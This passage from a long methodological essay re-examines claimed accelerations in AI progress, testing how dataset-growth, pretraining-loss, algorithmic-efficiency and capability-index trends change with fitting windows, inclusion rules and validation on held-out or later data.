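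Forecasts depend heavily on which growth rate is used. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that a model trained on all the usable public text on the indexed web would need about 400 trillion tokens, and gives 2028 as the median year for reaching that point. From the April 2025 record of 36 trillion tokens, datasets would reach 400 trillion in early 2027 if they grew 3.7x a year, in 2028 at 2.2x, and in mid-2030 at 1.6x. From the gpt-oss-120b estimate, growth of 3.7x a year would have exhausted the supply by mid-2026.

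These data can't show a recent shift at the frontier because the leading models are missing. Epoch AI's table has no dataset size for any Claude or Gemini model, or for GPT-5. The last flagship OpenAI model with a figure is GPT-4, from March 2023. Most later entries are models with downloadable weights or models from Chinese companies. The apparent slowdown after 2023, from 5.9x to 3.0x a year, could mean that these developers are reaching the limits of available text, or only that the small models had already dropped out of the sample. It is weak evidence about companies that keep their training data secret.

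### What survived

| Claim | Alternatives tried | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth sped up around 2012 | Starting the new era in 2010 or 2012; five times as many models | A large acceleration, but with a slope ratio of 3.4 to 3.8 instead of 7 |
| Compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 | Ending in 2015, 2020 or 2022 | The rate holds only for windows that end on the large runs of 2016–2017; the longer windows give 4.9 to 5.7 months |
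| Growth nearly stalled from 2018 to 2020 | Longer windows; leaving out AlphaGo | No lasting stall |
| A separate, slower large-scale trend began in late 2015 | Three cut-offs; record-setters; leaving out AlphaGo | A few companies did start much larger runs, but the evidence for a separate trend is weak |
| Frontier compute growth slowed around 2018 | Top 5 to top 20; with and without AlphaGo; all notable models | A slowdown among the largest models only, to between 3.3x and 4.8x a year |
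| Compute grows 4–5x a year | Several windows, model groups and developers | A good summary of growth through 2025; the rate since then is unknown |
| Language datasets grow 3.7x a year | Five other windows; record-setters | Only as an average over notable models since 2010; the largest datasets have grown about 2x a year since 2020 |
| Small language datasets disappeared around 2014–2015 | A later, larger table | Nothing; small datasets remained common until about 2020 |

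## Re-examining claims about pretraining loss and algorithmic efficiency

Pretraining loss measures part of what developers get from the compute and data they put into a model, but they rarely publish it. In November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of its base models (models with no training beyond pretraining) since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. The loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4 and then fell steeply in 2026.

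Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a hinge to these data for METR. In their fit, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, a slope ratio of 7.1. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model shown on the chart.

### Rebuilding the fit

Published comments on the chart give enough values for a rough reconstruction:

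| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 0.88 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 0.76 |

OpenAI gives the first two values, and IT之家 reports the next four from Kaplan's reply to OpenAI. The values for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are guesses based on *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 close to GPT-4.5. OpenAI also mentions a model at about 0.76 that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) infers from the chart's labels that this was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

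A hinge in mid-February 2026 through these nine values gives slopes of 0.019 and 0.154 a year, close to METR's. That makes the list good enough for trying other choices:

| Change to the fit | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.154 | 8 |
| Breakpoint at GPT-5.2 | 0.019 | 0.120 | 6.3 |
| Breakpoint at GPT-5.5 | 0.022 | 0.200 | 9.3 |
| Without GPT-4.5 | 0.018 | 0.164 | 9.2 |
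| Without GPT-3.5 | 0.003 | 0.178 | about 60 |

Moving the breakpoint by one model changes the ratio by less than a quarter. Leaving out GPT-4.5 also has little effect, but leaving out GPT-3.5 raises the ratio to about 60, because the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero. The recent slope is steadier, at 0.12 to 0.20 a year in every row, although in this reconstruction it depends heavily on GPT-6.2.

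GPT-4.5 affects the estimate more if the analyst uses only models that set a new record for lowest loss. It was larger than neighbouring models, and its loss of 0.876 remained about the best on the list until after GPT-5.5. The record fell by 0.039 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.068 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2, so a breakpoint at GPT-4.5 makes the later rate only 1.8 times the earlier one. This breakpoint hides how abrupt the 2026 gains were by spreading them over a longer period, but it also shows that OpenAI could already reach a lower loss in early 2025 by training a bigger model.

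### An acceleration or the end of a pause

As with the ECI, the flat stretch could be a pause. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 in a year. The 2026 rate of 0.156 is about twice that, rather than seven times. Dating GPT-3.5 by ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 shortens the interval to three and a half months and raises the earlier rate to 0.28 a year, faster than in 2026. Two models can't establish a normal rate of progress, but they are the only evidence in the series from before the flat years.

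gw argues that a pause followed by a catch-up should be the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research continued and its supply of computing power grew. It then fixed the problem and applied both at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough for a further large training run of three or four months.

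OpenAI similarly attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. However, it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. A catch-up could therefore have started the fall, and AI could be helping to prolong it.

The two explanations imply very different forecasts. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 in November 2026 to 0.69 in about five months. If 2026 only delivered delayed gains, the average rate since GPT-4, 0.041 a year, is a better guide, and the loss would reach 0.69 around August 2028.

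OpenAI's models kept improving while their pretraining loss stayed nearly flat. According to IT之家, GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149, although their losses differed by only about 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 137. Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the base model's loss doesn't measure. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore doesn't mean that the speed of AI progress changed sevenfold, and the public ECI can bend in 2024 and the loss in 2026 without contradiction.

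### How an irreducible loss bends the line

If E is the irreducible loss, the lowest that any model could reach, then

L = E + R

where R is the part that better models can still remove. Steady progress usually means that R shrinks by a constant percentage, not by a constant amount. An analyst who knew E would subtract it, take the logarithm of what is left and fit a line to that.

The irreducible loss, E, is unknown, and a wrong estimate of it can create a bend in the trend. Suppose E is 0.5, the total loss starts at 0.99, and the reducible part, R, shrinks by 20% every year. The total loss falls by 0.098 in the first year and 0.040 in the fifth, so a plot of it shows a slowdown. If the analyst subtracts 0.6 instead of 0.5 and plots the remainder on a log scale, the decline appears to accelerate, and is 1.8 times as fast in the fifth year as in the first.

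This can't explain away the 2026 acceleration. An ignored floor makes later progress look too slow, so subtracting one makes the acceleration larger. The next table uses the two-point slopes from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| No subtraction and no logarithm | 6.3 |
| 0 | 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.7 | 13 |

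The loss floor doesn't explain the flat years either. If GPT-4's loss had been close to it, later models could not have reached a loss 0.15 lower. But the floor does make the size of the ratio hard to interpret, because the same three losses give any value between 6 and 13, depending on the assumed floor.

### Could the measurement be wrong?

thezvi reports concern that the chart may not correct for a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o used o200k, which has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good.

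If o200k splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-3.5's loss on the new scale would be 1.04 instead of 0.99, and GPT-4's would be 0.96 instead of 0.91. The tokenizer change would then have hidden some progress during the flat stretch, and the two-point ratio would fall from 6.3 to 4.0. But a tokenizer change in 2024 would not explain the fall in loss in 2026.

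The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data. The small sample is a limited problem for a trend, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all. A change in training data would be more serious. If OpenAI trained its newer models on a larger share of code, their loss on code would improve faster than their general ability. OpenAI calls code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

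Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer. Low losses therefore don't depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's training runs, although one model from another company isn't enough to confirm when the trend changed.

Anthropic's data also suggest that loss can stay flat while models improve. Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December 2026, and it falls over time, as OpenAI's does. But IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

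OpenAI could settle the tokenizer question by reporting loss per byte of text instead of per token. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests this for comparisons between companies. Publishing the same curve for ordinary prose would help show whether the 2026 fall is specific to code.

### What algorithmic efficiency measures

A developer can lower pretraining loss by using more compute or by getting more from each operation. The second is called algorithmic efficiency, and researchers usually express progress in it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If that requirement falls 3x a year, a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train can be matched a year later with 3 × 10²⁴.

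Published estimates differ by a factor of almost 20:

| Estimate | Period | Measure of performance | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining performance | 3x | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models up to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6x | 4.6 months |
| Independent analysis, median | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16x | 3 months |
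| Independent analysis, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 57x | 2 months |

The rows of the table don't form a series, even though they appear to show a dramatic acceleration from top to bottom. They differ in period, models and definition of progress as well as in fitting window.

### Where the 6x comes from

Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They relate it to training compute F:

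C = k·ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, because Meta built each family with one recipe. The growth rate of b comes from frontier models, excluding those distilled from other models. The average k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

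The result depends on two growth rates that earlier fits have shown to be sensitive to the window. If capability rises by g a year and compute multiplies by m, the formula becomes

efficiency gain = e^(g ÷ k) ÷ m

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rises by 0.55 a year. With k at 0.168, compute would have to grow 26x a year to produce that rise alone. Compute grew about 4.5x a year, which leaves a factor of 5.9 a year to attribute to better algorithms.

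Because k is in an exponent, a small error in it has a large effect. Each family contains only four models:

| Family used for k | k | Compute needed to match a year's progress | After dividing by 4.5 | Published estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21x | 4.7x | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 16x | 3.5x | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 98x | 22x | 20x (7x to 50x) |

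Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range for the efficiency gain is 1x to 50x a year. They also estimated a gain of 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x, among models with the best algorithms for their time, whether or not those models were the most capable.

The fitting window affects the efficiency estimate as much as k does. The breakpoint search put a bend in April 2024, with capability rising 0.352 a year before it and 0.689 a year after. If k stays at 0.168 and compute grows 4.5x a year throughout, efficiency improves 1.8x a year before the bend and 13x a year after it. The capability slope nearly doubles, but the efficiency slope on a log scale more than quadruples, because dividing by compute growth subtracts the same amount from both log slopes and removes most of the smaller one.

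Moving the fitting window from before 2024 to after it could therefore account for most of the gap between 3x and 16x, even with the same method. The acceleration may still be real, but the efficiency figure is only as reliable as the break in the capability trend. The figure also includes gains from reasoning training as algorithmic improvements. Reasoning models often use much more compute to answer each question, which a measure based on training compute leaves out.

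### The estimates of 16x to 60x

The independent analysis examined how quickly later developers could catch up with a given level of capability. It used training compute data from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with thresholds every five points on the index. At each threshold, the analyst kept only models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute.

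The slopes vary widely, with compute requirements falling 8.6x a year at 20 points and about 30,000x a year at 45 points. A weighted mean of the slopes is 57x a year, which the analyst rounds to 60x, and the median is 16x. The analyst's best guess was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

A critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the results. Both developers had apparently used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so a later model could match theirs with much less compute and no great advance in algorithms. The critic suggested separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

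The analyst responded by removing both models and selecting the record-setters again. The weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. Grok 3 was the first model to pass the 45-point threshold, but the slope there was still about 3,300x a year after it was removed. Three other thresholds that included neither model gave rates of 17x to 26x. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still considered the method too sensitive to choices that should hardly matter.

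The critic was right that the weighted mean is sensitive to which thresholds are included. Leaving out the 45-point threshold lowers it from 57x to 25x. Leaving out the 25-point threshold too, where Llama 3.1 405B set the first record, lowers it to 17x, almost the same as the median. The 45-point slope is so steep largely because the fit extrapolates a yearly rate from less than seven months of data, covering six models from February to September 2025.

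Choosing the lowest compute at each threshold also selects on the outcome, which favors models whose compute was underestimated. Suppose ten models reach the same score with identical compute, but each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 2. The lowest estimate will be too low by a factor of about 2.9 on average. If the models came out over seven months, this error alone would look like an efficiency gain of about 6x a year. Over two and a half years, it would look like a gain of only about 1.5x a year. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of around 200x, mainly because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models.

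Excluding models that lack a compute estimate can also bias the result. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's tier and plausibly used less compute. Including o1 would have removed Grok 3 from the record-setters and made the slope shallower.

### Separating window, inclusion rule and definition

Moving only the start of the independent analysis from March 2023 to July 2024 barely changes the median, which becomes 17x, but raises the weighted mean to 71x. Within these two and a half years, the window therefore matters less than the choice between median and weighted mean.

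The choice of which compute estimates to include has a bigger effect on the median. The median is 13x with only the most reliable estimates, 16x with the next most reliable added, and 70x with all of them. Including all of them adds Grok 4, another model that used a great deal of compute. The weighted mean hardly changes, because it gives no weight to the highest thresholds.

The best comparison for isolating the effect of the definition is within the work of Ho and colleagues. When they measured catch-up directly on their own data, much as the independent analysis did, they found a median of about 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 400x. Changing the definition therefore raised their estimate from 6x to about 10x a year. They considered the direct method less reliable because they had little data for it.

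The largest step on a log scale is from 16x to 57x. Both figures use the same data, window and definition, and differ only in the averaging. The median is the better summary because a single steep threshold can't move it much.

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models support a rate well above 3x a year. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to 40x a year. Even the base models, which had no reasoning training, had similar scores. But the analyst picked two models that were unusually efficient when they came out, so the comparison is weak evidence about the average developer.

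Estimates of algorithmic progress can also depend on the amount of compute at which researchers compare algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a new technique saves 1.1x in a small training run but 4x in a very large one. If developers invent the technique when runs are small and researchers measure the saving after runs have grown 1,000-fold, some of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from the extra compute.

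Davidson proposes testing new algorithms at the old scale. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the efficiency gain looks like about 3.3x. Suppose the company instead uses the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain is 2.5x. The difference is modest when a company repeats the comparison every year or few months. But compute grew so much between 2012 and 2023 that the choice of scale could change an estimate for that whole period far more.

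## Checking a trend shift on data it was not fitted to

Adding a parameter never makes the fit to existing data worse, but it can make predictions worse. In the series built from twelve coin tosses, the true trend was 10 points a year throughout, yet the best hinge removed 41% of the single line's squared error. Six months after the last model, the hinge would be 4.9 points above the true trend and the single line 0.4 points above it. The hinge would be too high because it was fitted to a run of scores at the end of the series that were high by chance, and later scores would not be expected to continue that run.

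If the trend had really steepened, the single line would have predicted the new data less accurately than the line with a bend. Analysts can therefore use new data to distinguish a real bend from one that appeared by chance, provided they chose the trend models to compare before seeing that data.

### The expanding-window procedure

An analyst who doesn't want to wait for new models can hide some of the existing ones. Hiding them once makes the result depend on the cut-off date, so expanding-window validation repeats the exercise:

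1. Choose the rival trend models and an early cut-off date that leaves enough points to fit each of them.
2. Fit every rival using only the data up to the cut-off.
3. Predict the scores of all models released within a fixed horizon, such as the next six months. Calculate each rival's root mean square error, which is the square root of its average squared miss.
4. Move the cut-off forward by one model, refit and predict again.
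5. Average each rival's errors over all the cut-offs and compare them.

The next table does this with the ECI scores from September 2026. It compares a line through every record since GPT-4 with a line through only the records since September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

| Last model in the fit | Models predicted | Error of the line since GPT-4 | Error of the line since September 2024 |
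|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 3 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The newer line predicts better at all five cut-offs, with an average error of 1.6 points against 2.4. But the five results aren't independent, because the predictions cover only eight different models and most of those appear in several rows.

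The test also isn't completely blind. Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, so models from 2026 have slightly affected the 2025 scores used in these fits. A stricter test would use the scores as they stood at each cut-off.

### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

Epoch AI used this procedure to compare eight curves on each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

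| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Piecewise line | A line or a trend with one breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
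| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ | Constant percentage growth in the index |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

The first cut-off left at least four or five points for each curve. It was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2.

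Epoch AI measured errors at five horizons: the next model only, and all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It prepared the data in four ways and, for two of them, averaged the errors in two ways. This gave six rankings per metric at each horizon, or 24 across all metrics. Epoch AI chose six months as its main horizon in advance, which greatly limited its freedom to pick a favourable result, because it had 24 rankings to choose from instead of 120.

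To test how much the top ranking depended on individual observations, Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn and ranked the curves again. For daily data, it dropped blocks of 10% instead. It included a curve in the set of best-performing curves if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a dataset of 20 or fewer models, a curve can qualify by beating the winner in a single trial, so the set is a list of close competitors, not a formal confidence set.

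The reasoning split predicted best across the three metrics that showed an acceleration. It gave reasoning models a one-off jump and a slope roughly 2–3 times as steep as that of other models. But on each metric, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

For WeirdML V2, the single line predicted best. One possible reason is that developers haven't directed recent reinforcement learning at tasks with such tight limits on attempts and tools. Another is that this test started late. Reasoning models had been out for four months by January 2025, so even the first fit could include some of them.

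The choice of curves also limits the result, because Epoch AI constrained the five smooth curves so that none could bend downwards. That constraint suits a study of whether progress has sped up, but it excluded S-curves from the comparison. The study is therefore much better evidence that progress accelerated than that it will keep accelerating.

### Does splitting by model type avoid the search?

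Epoch AI's ECI slopes of 14 and 6 points a year come from grouping models by type and fitting a line to each group. This is an improvement on the April 2024 breakpoint, which came from a search over thousands of dates.

In practice, separating reasoning from non-reasoning models is close to splitting them by date. Non-reasoning models set every overall ECI record before September 12, 2024, and reasoning models set every later one, so the "line since September 2024" in the expanding-window table is also the line for reasoning models. The two groups overlap for less than six months because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model.

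Analysts also proposed the split after they had seen scores rise faster. An expanding window fits each curve only to earlier scores, but the person who chose the curves had already seen the later ones. In June 2024, the first cut-off for the ECI, no reasoning model was on the market, so a forecaster could not have fitted a line to such models. Epoch AI adds that developers made several changes in the same few months: models used more computation to answer each question, training relied more on reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning. Splitting the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

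Pairs of closely related models give a better test of model type, because they hold the date nearly constant:

| Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | Gap in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), 139.7 | 6.6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025), 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025), 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025), 144.8 | 5.7 |

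These gaps support the one-off jump but give little support to a steeper slope. If reasoning models gain 8 points a year on other models, the gap should have widened by about 4 points between January and July 2025, but the Qwen gap is slightly smaller than the DeepSeek one. Three pairs from different companies are not enough to decide between a jump and a steeper slope, particularly as developers may have used some of the same training methods on their non-reasoning models.

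The ratio of the slopes also depends on whether the non-reasoning line includes GPT-4. The reasoning slope is 2.2 times the non-reasoning slope with GPT-4 included, but only 1.3 times if the non-reasoning line starts one record later, at Claude 3 Opus. So the ECI data support the jump better than they support a slope 2–3 times as steep.

### Checking each release as it arrives

A related check, called a walk-forward analysis, repeats the original test at every earlier release. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview by refitting its index as of each earlier release date. If every new model had looked like a break when it came out, the Mythos Preview result would mean little. Anthropic described this check in the system card but published no separate result for it.

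The check matters because a new model's first score can be too high. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro, the newest record-setter, scored 4.0 points above GPT-5. By September 2026 its lead was 3.1 points. Some of the change may be due to the two datasets having different entry rules. But if new models usually lose about a quarter of their lead this way, the end of the trend will tend to look a little too steep.

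Later releases are a stronger test. The first two, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, landed on the old trend, according to Anthropic.

Three of Anthropic's later system cards allow a more careful comparison. The last two columns of this table project scores from Mythos Preview's 158.9 in April 2026, one at the old rate of 13.6 points a year and the other at 1.9 times that rate.

| Model | AECI (95% interval) | Prediction at the old slope | Prediction at 1.9x |
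|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 161.3 | 163.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 162.9 | 166.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | about 165 | about 170 |

In June, Anthropic argued that a compounding acceleration would have put Mythos 5 further above the old trend than Mythos Preview. Instead the gap stayed about the same, as it would after a one-off jump. Mythos 5's score matches the one-off jump prediction almost exactly, but this is weak evidence against a steeper slope, because the two predictions were only 2 points apart at that stage and the interval for Mythos 5 was 8 points wide.

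In July, Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called the evidence inconclusive, because Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 roughly on the trend it had seen since Mythos Preview. By then the two predictions were about 5 points apart, and Mythos 5.1 scored below both. Anthropic recalculates all its scores for each card, so differences of a point or so mean little, but a jump fits these models' scores better than steady growth at 1.9x does.

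METR's estimate of 1.9x is higher partly because it includes unreleased models. New public data are a fair test of a claim about public models, but they can be misleading about progress inside a company.

### Four curves that fit equally well

Even a good fit to all the available data may leave the forecast very uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the results behind METR's Time Horizon 1.1 with a Bayesian model that assigns each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Ability can follow one of four curves over time.

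The four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about 6 points, and by about 3 when the analysis includes METR's older models. Yet the curves give very different dates for two 50% time horizons:

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
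| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The 95% intervals in brackets are too narrow, as the post acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

The four curves tie partly because this method leaves out results from across the dataset, so each missing result usually falls between earlier and later models that remain in the fit. All four curves give similar predictions within that range. They diverge after the last model, where only a test on later data can compare them. When Epoch AI ran such a test on METR's time horizons, several accelerating curves still scored close to the best one.

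The trend may still have a break despite the tie. The post didn't fit a hinge, partly because the version 1.1 data begin at about the time of the supposed bend. Adding the older models introduces a visible kink that a smooth curve doesn't fit well. The post also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

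### Fixing a test in advance

The most convincing check is a prediction that someone writes down before the new scores exist. It needs five entries:

1. **Breakpoint:** Name the date at which the trend may change, or an outside event that fixes the date. "The release of the first model trained mainly by AI" would do if the analyst also states how to recognise it.
2. **Metric:** Give the exact version and definition, and say what happens if the publisher revises it.
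3. **Inclusion rule:** State which models count and how to treat near ties.
4. **Rival models:** Write down the number that each rival predicts, with an interval.
5. **Date of judgement:** Choose a date by which the predictions differ by more than the expected error, and state which result would count against each rival.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* came close to this. It proposed watching whether Mythos Preview could reach a time horizon of about 6 hours at an 80% success rate, which would be six months of progress in two. But a forecaster could pass or fail this test depending on how the 80% success rate is defined. In the comments on the Bayesian reanalysis, METR's figure for what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5 is 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gives about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen one.

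The scale can also move. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) reports that Anthropic at first set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. The two versions are 4.3 points apart on the public index. Moving every score by the same amount would not change a slope ratio, but it could make a forecast of a particular score badly wrong.

The AECI's inclusion rule shows why it helps to decide beforehand how to treat near ties. Anthropic's slope ratio uses only models that advance its frontier. Opus 5 beat the previous highest score by 0.8 points, but Anthropic left it out as a non-frontier model because the lead was too small to be statistically meaningful. That choice is defensible, but Anthropic's original description of the rule doesn't include this condition. Including Opus 5 would have made recent growth look slower.

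In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR had two candidate doubling times for AI time horizons, a long-run estimate of seven months and a tentative one of three to five. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 50 minutes, a seven-month doubling time predicts 122 minutes for November 2025, and a four-month one predicts 238. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes. *METR Time Horizons* reasonably treats the later models as confirmation of the faster rate. One model would not have been enough to confirm it, because the interval for Opus 4.5 includes both predictions and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days earlier, scored 162 minutes.

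Recorded expectations are useful even without a formal test. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR's 95% interval, 1.5x to 2.8x, is entirely above that range. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the team's surprise makes it less likely that its expectations shaped the result.

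### How long a fair test takes

Epoch AI has published a forecast that could serve as a test. Its reasoning trend, based on data downloaded on September 1, 2026, predicts an ECI record of 170.0 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4. A record above that interval would be evidence of a faster trend.

The test will miss many real changes if the judgement date is too early. If the growth rate doubled on September 1, 2026, it would take about six months for a new record to have a 50% chance of exceeding the interval. If the rate increased 1.5-fold, it would take about 15 months. Using several records together would shorten the wait, but reasoning models have set a new record only about once every seven or eight weeks, so six months would add three or four points.

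No model sets a new record during a stall, so a test for one should compare the highest score available each day with the predicted score, rather than look only at record-setting models. The test also needs a rule for handling revised scores. Epoch AI changed its estimation method in November, so anyone running the test should refit the old trend to the revised scores before comparing it with new models.

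Benchmarks can also become too easy before the judgement date. The 95% interval for Anthropic's AECI scores was 6.7 points wide for Mythos Preview and 10.8 points wide for Mythos 5.1. At the old rate, 10.8 points is more than nine months of progress. On METR's scale, the straight-line and quadratic forecasts diverge at a time horizon of about a month of work, roughly ten times the 16 hours above which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

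A forecaster can sometimes choose a measure that tests will be able to capture for longer. Before METR had tested the newest models, abstatisticalconsulting predicted their time horizons from their AECI scores. The 50% horizons might be too long for METR's tasks to measure, but the 80% horizons should still be within range, so abstatisticalconsulting planned to compare its 80% predictions with METR's results.
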